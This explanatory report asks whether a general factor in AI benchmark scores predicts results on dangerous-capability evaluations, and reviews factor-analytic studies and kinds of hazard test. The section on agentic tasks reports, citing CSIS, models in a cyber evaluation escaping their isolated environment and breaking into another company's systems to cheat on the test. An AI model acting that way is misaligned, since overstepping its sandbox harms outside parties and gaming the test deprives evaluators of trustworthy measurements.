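# Does One General Capability Factor Predict AI Performance on Dangerous-Capability Tasks?

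## What are a general capability factor and a dangerous-capability task?

A general capability factor is the single dimension that best summarises how AI models differ across many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one number per model, its general score, captures much of the information in its benchmark results. A dangerous-capability task tests skill that could help cause severe harm, such as weapons-relevant biology or breaking into computer networks, and an evaluation made of such tasks is a hazard test. A developer or regulator learns little from running hazard tests if general scores already predict the results, but anything the general scores miss could determine a safety decision.

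### From a table of scores to one number

The table below has models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The scores are invented percentages, and the average of the three benchmarks is a crude general score.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Average | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 55 | 65 | 35 |
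| E | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two columns move together. It is calculated by standardising each column (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), multiplying each model's two standardised scores and averaging the products. An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The square of r is the share of one column's variance (the average squared distance from its mean) that a straight-line fit on the other column accounts for. Here knowledge and maths correlate at 0.99, knowledge and coding at 0.96, and maths and coding at 0.94.

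The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. In 1904 he reported that schoolchildren's results in different subjects all correlated positively with one another and with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Classics and French correlated at 0.83. The weakest correlation among his six measures, between musical talent and pitch discrimination, was 0.40. He inferred that every test draws on a general ability and on an ability specific to that test.

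Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models, with model releases in place of schoolchildren, and distinguishes two claims. The first is that scores correlate, so one number summarises them. This is a statistical regularity, and prediction requires nothing more. The second is that a single capacity inside the model produces the correlation. This is a further theory, and it is contested. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that positive correlations also arise when each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities.

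Principal component analysis is the most common way to reduce the table to one number per model. The analyst standardises every column to a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first principal component. Each further component is uncorrelated with those before it, and there are as many components as benchmarks. Ten standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 10, and papers report the first component's share of that total as "variance explained".

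Suppose that ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73. The first component then weights them equally and has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.73 = 7.57, about 76% of the total. Each of the other nine components has a variance of 0.27, less than 3% of the total. The 76% is the average correlation, slightly inflated, so it adds no information beyond the correlations themselves. For k benchmarks with a common correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. At r = 0.73, that share is 86.5% for two benchmarks, 76% for ten and a little over 73% for a hundred.

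Real correlations are never all equal, yet the formula holds up well. Krakauer grouped models by release period and analysed each group on the same four benchmarks. In three of the groups the mean correlations were 0.90, 0.73 and 0.72, from which the formula gives 92.5%, 80% and 79%. The reported shares are 92%, 80% and 79%. Where correlations are unequal the formula gives a floor: in the remaining group, with a mean correlation of 0.43, the share was 64% against a floor of 57%. (The groups held between three and eight models each, so they are good for checking arithmetic and not for much else.)

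The choice of tests matters more than their number. Suppose five maths benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.9, as do five writing benchmarks, but the correlation between any maths benchmark and any writing benchmark is only 0.3. The first component explains 92% of the variance in the maths tests alone. When the same models are analysed on all ten tests, it explains 61%, and a second component, which contrasts maths with writing, explains another 31%. The choice of models also matters, because correlations between tests fall when the models are all of similar ability (range restriction).

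Factor analysis, the method that grew out of Spearman's work, begins with an assumption about where scores come from. With a single factor, the standardised score of model i on benchmark j is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where g is the model's position on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading, meaning how strongly its scores move with the factor, and e is everything peculiar to that benchmark. Under this model any two benchmarks correlate at the product of their loadings. Ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.73 must therefore each have a loading of √0.73, about 0.85, and the factor accounts for 73% of each one's variance. The first principal component's 76% included a little of the remaining 27%, which the benchmarks do not share at all.

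*Factor Analysis* (Tavakol and Wetzel, 2020), a guide for medical educators, gives an example of four test items with loadings of 0.86, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.58. Squaring a loading gives the share of that item's variance that the factor explains, which here ranges from 34% to 74%. The average of the squares, 52%, is the share of the total variance explained. Tavakol and Wetzel warn that principal component analysis often inflates loadings because it does not separate the variance that items share from the variance unique to each item.

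Papers also differ in what they mean by a loading. Krakauer lists the weights that make up the component, which run from 0.44 to 0.46 for a set of five benchmarks. The component's variance is 4.50, and multiplying the weights by its square root gives the benchmarks' correlations with the component, which are 0.93 to 0.98. A reader who mistook the weights for correlations would greatly underestimate how closely the benchmarks track the factor.

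*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. It uses factor analysis rather than principal components because factor analysis keeps the variance that tasks share and discards the variance specific to one task, which the paper treats as noise. This is sensible for summarising models but less suited to hazard tests, because if a collection of benchmarks contains only one virology test, any virology skill that the other tests don't measure is discarded along with the noise.

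### What the general score leaves over

A residual is the part of a model's test result that its general score does not predict. In the invented table, the best-fitting line predicts a hazard score of about 0.9 times the average, minus 15. Model C scores 40 where the line predicts 30, a residual of +10. Model D scores 35 where the line predicts 44, a residual of −9. D has a higher average than C but a lower hazard score, even though the correlation between the two measures is 0.94, which most people would call very strong.

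Some of those ten points may be luck. A model that would answer 40% of such questions correctly in the long run will typically score about 5 points above or below that on a 100-question test. Graders also make mistakes, and a model may answer the same question differently on two runs. Residual variance therefore consists of noise and specific variance, which reflects real skill in the domain.

Separating specific variance from noise requires the test's reliability, which is the share of its variance that would reappear if researchers ran an equivalent test on the same models. Suppose a hazard test correlates with the general score at 0.90. The general score then accounts for 0.81 of the test's variance and leaves 0.19. If the test's reliability is 0.90, noise makes up 0.10 of that and specific variance the other 0.09. If its reliability is only 0.81, there is no specific variance, and every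 departure from what the general score predicts is chance. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the variance is specific to the test if a paper reports the correlation without the reliability.

Even a repeatable residual may not reflect skill. Safeguards (the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop a model from giving help it could otherwise give) can lower a score by the same amount on every run. A badly chosen prompt can do the same, and neither effect would show up in a measure of reliability.

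### When a hazard test adds information

Incremental validity is how much a test improves the prediction of an outcome for someone who already has the general score. The standard measure is the partial correlation. Regress the hazard test T on the general score G and keep the residuals, do the same for the outcome Y, and correlate the two sets of residuals. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

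$$r_{TY\cdot G} = \frac{r_{TY} - r_{TG}\,r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TG}^2)(1 - r_{YG}^2)}}$$

Suppose the hazard test correlates at 0.90 with the general score, and the outcome correlates at 0.70 with the test and 0.75 with the general score. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.025, and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.4375), or about 0.288. The partial correlation between the test and the outcome, controlling for the general score, is therefore about 0.09. On its own, the test looks like a good predictor, with a correlation of 0.70, but adding it to the general score raises the explained share of the outcome's variance only from 56.3% to 56.6%.

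If the outcome correlated with the test at 0.80 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would rise to 0.43 and the explained share to about 64%. When a test and a general score are very highly correlated, the partial correlation depends on small differences between large correlations, which small samples cannot estimate precisely. With 30 models, a 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.29 to 0.44, so a study of that size could not distinguish a useless test from a valuable one.

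The method's other weakness is noise in the control variable. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure with a reliability of 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained, so ice cream sales appeared to predict drownings even after accounting for heat. This false finding appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions, and a larger sample makes it more likely because it makes the leftover confounding easier to detect.

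A general score built from a handful of benchmarks is also a noisy measure of the general factor. Suppose a hazard test measures no specific skill, and that it and the general score each measure the general factor with a reliability of 0.80. Suppose also that the outcome correlates with the true factor at 0.80 and depends on nothing else the test measures. The partial correlation between the test and the outcome, controlling for the general score, is then 0.34. The test improves the prediction only because it measures general ability a second time, and another maths benchmark would have worked as well. An analyst has to allow for error in the general score before crediting a hazard test with domain-specific information. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend doing this with structural equation models, which estimate that error explicitly, instead of ordinary regression.

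### Kinds of hazard test

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet this definition, and whether it does depends partly on who is using the model. A novice, a trained expert and a state weapons programme start with different skills, money and equipment, so the same answer from the same model may be worthless to one and decisive for another.

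In the cheapest hazard tests, a model answers written questions on, say, virology or laboratory troubleshooting, and a grader compares the answers with a key or with experts' results. These tests have the same format as ordinary benchmarks, so their scores should follow the general score closely. They also become less useful as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a range of biology and chemistry tests. Once the top models all score near the maximum, which is called saturation, a test no longer separates them and its correlations mean little.

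Agentic tasks give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice network. They resemble the harmful activity more closely, but their scores vary for more reasons, since results depend on the tools, the time limit and the software through which the model acts. Models can also cheat. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A score obtained this way doesn't measure performance on the assigned tasks, although the break-in did demonstrate the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

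Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. One group works with the model, another works without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, a bit over half of the other group would have. A trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. Uplift trials come closest to measuring harm, but each one covers only a model or two, so they hardly ever provide the full column of scores needed to compute a correlation.

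Most dangerous-capability tests fall into a few domains. Cyberattacks are entirely digital, so a test can include much of the real activity. In biology and chemistry, someone with a good answer from a model still needs materials and laboratory skill to cause harm, and CSIS judges the physical and institutional barriers around nuclear weapons to be even higher. Developers also test for automated AI research because they think models that can speed up the development of their successors could leave less time for oversight.

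Some relevant systems cannot be included in the table. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used language models trained on genomes to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the nearly 300 designs they synthesised and tested, 16 were viable. These models cannot be tested on maths or coding benchmarks, so they have no general score that could be used to predict their performance on dangerous-capability tasks.

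### Ranking, level and harm

"Does the general score predict hazard-test results?" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

"Predict" can mean that the general score puts models in the same order as their performance on dangerous-capability tasks. A rank correlation measures this by replacing each score with the model's place in the ranking and then correlating the places. An evaluator with limited time can use the order to decide which models to examine first.

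"Predict" can mean that the general score forecasts the level a model will reach on a hazard test. A developer needs such a forecast if it plans to add safeguards once a model passes a set mark. A general score that ranks models well does not necessarily forecast their levels well. Suppose four models have general scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130 and hazard scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. A line through them predicts a hazard score of 50 for the next model, which has a general score of 140, but it scores 80. Across all five models the ranking is still perfect and the ordinary correlation is 0.94, but the forecast was 30 points too low. The relevant figure is therefore the typical error, in hazard-test points, on models not used to fit the line.

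It can also mean that the general score, or the hazard test, predicts real harm. The two biology trials show that a test result may not carry over to an outcome, since help in writing a protocol did not lead to a detectable advantage in the lab. CSIS argues that evaluators should ask what a model adds to the tools a particular actor already has, and which physical and human obstacles remain. Neither a general score nor a question-and-answer test provides that information. No one has measurements of the real-world harm from each model to use as Y in the partial-correlation formula, so researchers have to substitute something measurable, such as an uplift trial or a panel of experts. The quality of an incremental validity estimate then depends on how well the substitute represents real harm.

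## How many dimensions do AI benchmark scores have?

Researchers analysing benchmark scores have found one, three or eight dimensions, but their findings are more similar than these counts. Scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, and in the larger studies that extract a single general dimension, that dimension explains about half to three-quarters of the variance. The counts differ mainly because the researchers used different benchmarks, models and rules for deciding when to keep another dimension.

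### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of benchmarks. Most of the models dated from the GPT-3 era, and some were very small. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. The paper found three factors using the Hull method, which stops adding factors when the gain in fit no longer justifies the extra complexity.

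They interpreted the three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension covers tasks such as answering questions about a passage or summarising a news article. Reasoning covers maths problems and pattern puzzles. Language modelling is predicting the next piece of text, which three of the tasks measure directly. Comprehension explains 33% of the variance. The other two shares are 31% for reasoning and 17% for language modelling, matched to the factors using the squared loadings.

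Language modelling is plausibly a separate dimension, because instruction tuning seems to lower language modelling scores while raising reasoning scores. Instruction tuning is a common form of further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). This makes sense, since the training shifts a model from continuing text towards giving useful answers. The two models in the sample with the highest language modelling scores, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J, scored below average on both comprehension and reasoning.

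The evidence for the reasoning factor is weaker. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, in units close to standard deviations, and the next-highest model scored 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27. The overall fit was also poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for 0.95. A Bayesian factor analysis produced nearly the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it could not remove the dependence on those two.

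A year later, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* reported one dominant factor. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, and removed entries that looked like variants of one another, leaving 591. They built 12 tests from the benchmark questions. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73.

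Ilić and Gignac counted the factors with a parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeps only the real table's dimensions that are larger than those in the random tables. The analysis suggested one factor, though they note that the procedure gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases. A simple one-factor model fitted the correlations badly, and so did a two-factor model.

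The structure that did fit was a bifactor structure, in which every test loads on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also share a smaller factor. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. The smaller factor had an average loading of 0.50 on its tests. Three pairs of tests also needed an extra link between them. The general factor therefore doesn't account for everything the tests have in common.

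The choice of tests strengthened the general factor. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they are almost the same test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the 65.6%.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. Ilić and Gignac had no next-word prediction tasks, so they could not have found a language modelling factor. The rest comes largely from how they divided the shared variance. Burnell and colleagues' data also contain a large general component. They had 27 tasks with a mean correlation of 0.56, so by the formula given earlier, the first principal component accounts for 58% or more of the variance. Their method spread this general component over three correlated factors (the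 correlation between comprehension and reasoning is 0.51, for example), but the same data could also suit a bifactor structure, which assigns it to a general factor by design.

### From eight factors back to one

Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors from their table of 60 models and 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as general language understanding, long-document reading, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. All 60 models were instruction-tuned, and the open ones had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

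Two of their choices favour a high count. One is the rule for keeping factors, which combined a target of 85% of the variance with the Kaiser rule, which keeps any dimension whose variance exceeds 1, the variance of a single standardised test. This threshold is easy to pass when there are nearly as many tests as models. If 60 models had taken 44 completely unrelated tests, chance alone would push about 18 of the 44 dimensions above 1, and the largest would have a variance a little over 3. These figures follow from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes random tables. Real tests share variance, which leaves less variance for noise, so the eight factors needn't be spurious, but the rule is weak evidence for them.

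The other choice is varimax rotation. Factor analysis determines the space that the factors span, but the analyst can rotate the axes within it. Varimax rotates them so that each factor loads heavily on a few tests and lightly on the rest, while keeping the factors uncorrelated. This rarely leaves a factor on which every test loads heavily. The absence of a general factor among the eight is therefore a product of the method and isn't evidence against one.

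Maimon and colleagues make a better argument with their stability checks. In five trials, they removed a random 30% of the models, and the eight factors always stayed within 14 degrees of their original directions. Removing any one task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. When they used only six or seven factors, distinct skills merged. These results suggest that the table of scores has repeatable structure beyond a single dimension, at least for models like these. But when they fitted the factors to 48 older models and applied them to 12 newer ones, the reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42.

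Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. They attribute this to a few question-answering tasks that happen to match what voters like. Even so, averaging the factor scores has no advantage here for someone who wants a single overall score.

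A study of more recent models went back to one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, introduce a set of tests called NeuroCognition, and as background they analysed existing scores for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings were:

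| Benchmark | Main content | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.943 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 0.926 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.922 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.875 |
| AIME 2025 | competition maths | 0.870 |
| IFBench | following instructions | 0.861 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 0.834 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 0.825 |
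| τ-bench | customer-service tasks with tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 0.768 |

The squared loadings give the share of each test's variance that the factor explains. That share is 89% for GPQA Diamond and 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, and the remaining 11% and 41% are noise and test-specific variance combined. Because the shares differ this much, the total of 75% is a poor guide to any one test, and the share for a hazard test could fall at either end of this range or outside it.

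The NeuroCognition tests are not among the usual benchmarks. In one of them, a model completes a grid of shapes, as in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in people. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and the low correlation could easily be due to chance. The combined score on all the NeuroCognition tests correlated with the standard average at 0.86.

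### Looking inside the benchmarks

All of these studies worked with total scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, worked with answers to individual questions, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models hosted by Hugging Face. Question-level data can show whether the questions within a benchmark have something in common beyond general ability. Their bifactor structure splits the tendency of model i to answer question j of benchmark k correctly into three parts:

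$$y_{ikj} = \lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\, g_i + \lambda^{(f)}_{kj}\, f_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj}$$

Here g is general ability, f is an ability specific to that benchmark, and ε is the remainder specific to a single question. An ordinary factor analysis of total scores combines f and ε.

They compared this structure with five others. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers held back from the fit. It is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted value than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The error column is the average size of the prediction error on those answers.

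| Structure | RMSEA | AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| General factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

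The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits the correlations best but is nearly the worst at predicting new answers, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues adopted the bifactor structure, which does well on both measures. One general factor alone reaches an AUC of 0.90, so it accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, but the benchmark-specific factors improve the predictions further. Six unrelated factors predict as well as the bifactor structure because each can draw on a model's other answers in the same benchmark. However, they fit the correlations between benchmarks poorly because they assume those correlations are zero.

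The benchmark-specific part can include things other than skill, such as familiarity with a question format or training on material that resembles the benchmark. Some pairs of questions also remained related under all six structures, so none of the structures accounts for everything the models have in common. The submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did.

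The sample also contains fewer than 4,000 independent models, because many are fine-tuned versions, mergers or compressed copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that including such related models makes estimates look more precise than they are and skews the structure towards the largest families. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their entries because of this problem. They got very similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which is reassuring about their filtering but doesn't show that the remaining models are independent.

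### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most tables of benchmark scores are incomplete. Developers report results on current benchmarks and skip old ones, so two models released three years apart may have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general score designed for such tables. It combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

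Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Every model m gets one number, its ability C. Every benchmark b gets two: a difficulty D, and a slope α that says how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. A logistic curve turns these into a predicted score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

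When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% when ability is far above difficulty, and towards zero when it is far below. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions are as close as possible to the scores that exist. An old model and a new one with no benchmarks in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models have been tested on both sets of benchmarks.

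In this invented example, a model scores 90% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.5. Inverting the curve gives ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and dividing by the slope gives an ability of 1.46. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the model's predicted score is σ(2 × (1.46 − 2)) = σ(−1.07), or about 26%.

If the model had scored 92% on the easy benchmark, its estimated ability would have been 1.63 and the prediction would have been 32%. A difference of two points near the top of one benchmark changes the prediction for the next by six or seven points. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore measures strong models poorly, so the index needs several benchmarks for each model.

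The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. An ECI value therefore has meaning only relative to other models' values and the benchmarks' difficulties.

The curve also removes a distortion that can make scores seem to have more factors than they do. If five models have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two benchmarks have a slope of 2 and difficulties of −2 and 2, the models score 50%, 88%, 98%, 99.8% and almost 100% on the easy benchmark, and almost 0%, 0.2%, 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. A single ability determines every score, and both benchmarks rank the models identically. Yet the correlation between the benchmarks is only 0.44, because the weak models differ mostly on the easy benchmark and the strong models mostly on the hard one.

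Principal component analysis and ordinary factor analysis assume linear relationships, so they may split such a pattern into two dimensions, an "easy" one and a "hard" one. Something like this may have happened in Maimon and colleagues' study, which found that easy, nearly saturated tasks loaded on the general language factor while harder tasks formed separate factors, and that difficulty often mattered more than subject.

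The ECI cannot show that a model is stronger in some areas than in others. Two models with the same ability get the same predicted score on any given benchmark, even if one is better at programming and the other at mathematics. A Bayesian extension of the index instead places each model on four axes. Statistical models of this kind usually give each benchmark a separate slope for each axis and replace the single ability in the curve with a weighted sum of the AI model's four abilities. Because the extension is Bayesian, the analyst starts with a prior range for every quantity and gets an estimated range back, which is wider where scores are scarce.

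Adding axes means estimating more abilities from the same scores. With four axes, we have to estimate four abilities from a model's eight benchmark scores. Extra axes also nearly always improve the fit to scores already in the table, so it is more useful to compare errors on scores left out of the fit. Choosing four axes doesn't by itself show that models differ in four ways.

### What remains after the first component

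Epoch AI found that ECI values reproduce benchmark scores very well, but when it ran a principal component analysis on the underlying data, the first component explained only about half the variance. These results are compatible because much of the variation in scores comes from some benchmarks being easier than others. The ECI's difficulty values account for that variation, whereas a principal component analysis removes it first by subtracting each benchmark's average score.

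For the component analysis, Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had several reasoning settings, it used the best result. It then applied a logit transformation, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The main benchmarks in the first component all have positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. They cover science, programming, maths and games, so no single subject dominates the component.

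In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest looked like noise. The second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", gives positive weights to tests of office work, computer use and a factory-building game. Its main negative weights are on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o.

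The second component is statistically borderline, but it deserves more attention because it matches something known independently. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models stood out on agentic tasks but were unexceptional at advanced maths, as we would expect if a developer's priorities affected its models' scores. Six of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component are not among the twelve that carry 80% of the first component's weight. A general score built mostly from those twelve could therefore miss a difference in agentic skill that the other benchmarks would reveal.

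In a separate study, Epoch's researchers found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so the ECI accounts for between 21% and 92% of the variance in a benchmark's scores. These correlations are slightly inflated for benchmarks that are inputs to the ECI, because each is partly being compared with itself.

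By the earlier formula, correlations of about 0.73 should give the first component about three-quarters of the variance, but it accounts for only half. Part of the gap probably arises because the two analyses cover different benchmarks. A pairwise correlation needs models that have taken both benchmarks, which favours popular benchmarks, while the component analysis also included more specialised tests of vision and computer use. The treatment of missing scores may explain some of the rest.

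### Why the count changes

Four of the studies report enough to compare the size of their tables with the number of factors they found.

| Study | Models | Tests | Models per test | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 49 | 1 general, 1 smaller |

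The studies with barely more models than tests found several factors, while those with many models per test found one dominant factor. Sample size may explain the difference, because correlations estimated from few models are imprecise. Burnell and colleagues' estimate of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning has a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.73, so the two factors could be weakly or strongly related. With 591 independent models, the interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.57. But the studies with few models per test also had the widest range of tests, which may have revealed more factors. The data in the table aren't enough to tell whether sample size or the range of tests explains the difference.

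The way an analyst fills in missing scores can raise or lower the number of dimensions a table of scores appears to have. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and half the models, chosen at random, lack a score on one of them. If the analyst fills each gap with that benchmark's average, the correlation drops to 0.57, and the table appears to have more dimensions. If the analyst instead fills each gap with a score predicted from the model's result on the other benchmark, the correlation rises to 0.88, and the table appears to have fewer.

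Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This is closer to the second method, since it assumes that models with similar scores on the benchmarks they share would have similar scores on the others. It may also make related models look more alike than they are. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores will come from them, and a component that separates Claude from other models will do so a little more clearly than it should. Maimon and colleagues avoided this problem by running every model on every task themselves. The ECI avoids it by fitting only the scores that exist, though it still depends on which results developers chose to publish.

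Any of these methods can find a factor only if several tests share something the others lack. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM contained a group of tasks that measured it. With only one such task, the skill would have been indistinguishable from noise in that task's scores. Ilić and Gignac had questions on computer security, but they averaged them with questions on marketing, global facts and miscellaneous trivia before the analysis, so no security factor could have appeared.

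## Why does one dimension dominate, and does it hold among frontier models?

One dimension could dominate benchmark scores because models have a single underlying ability, because developers improve many separate abilities at once, or because larger and newer models do better at everything. Each would make scores rise and fall together, but they have different implications for a skill that no benchmark covers. The general factor is still strong in recent data, but it is much less useful for comparing two closely matched frontier models.

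### One ability, many abilities, or size and date

Epoch AI describes the first two explanations as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and work that improves one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together there because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on each one.

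AI history has examples of both narrow and general capabilities. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Large language models trained mainly to predict the next piece of web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Suppose a new test measures an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. General scores would predict the results well in the deep world but poorly in the contingent world, where one developer's models could jump ahead as soon as it decided to work on the skill. If size or release date drives every score, the new test would correlate with the general score only to the extent that the skill improves with size or date. Either of two models of the same size and age could then score higher on the test.

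Epoch AI proposes a test of this kind, using an unusual benchmark whose questions have not leaked into training data. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual. Benchmarks that top models do badly on also get more attention, which could make low correlations look more common than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the contingent world in its "Claudiness" component, and stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data. Neither is conclusive, because training on specialised data might still improve other skills.

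Psychologists still disagree, as Spearman and Thomson did, about what produces the general factor in people. In studies that Krakauer cites, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, and general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Proposed explanations include Thomson's overlapping abilities, processing speed, and abilities that reinforce one another as a person develops.

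### Giving every model the same practice

Experiments with open models can separate ability from practice for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same training on a benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this raised the average agreement between rankings from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of about 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it.

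Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave extra training to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Each model was trained on only one question with a known answer, then on the rest of the benchmark, with its own most common answer to each question treated as correct. The fine-tuned versions had beaten the original by an average of 27 percentage points, and giving all the models this extra training removed almost all of that gap. One exception, a version fine-tuned on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

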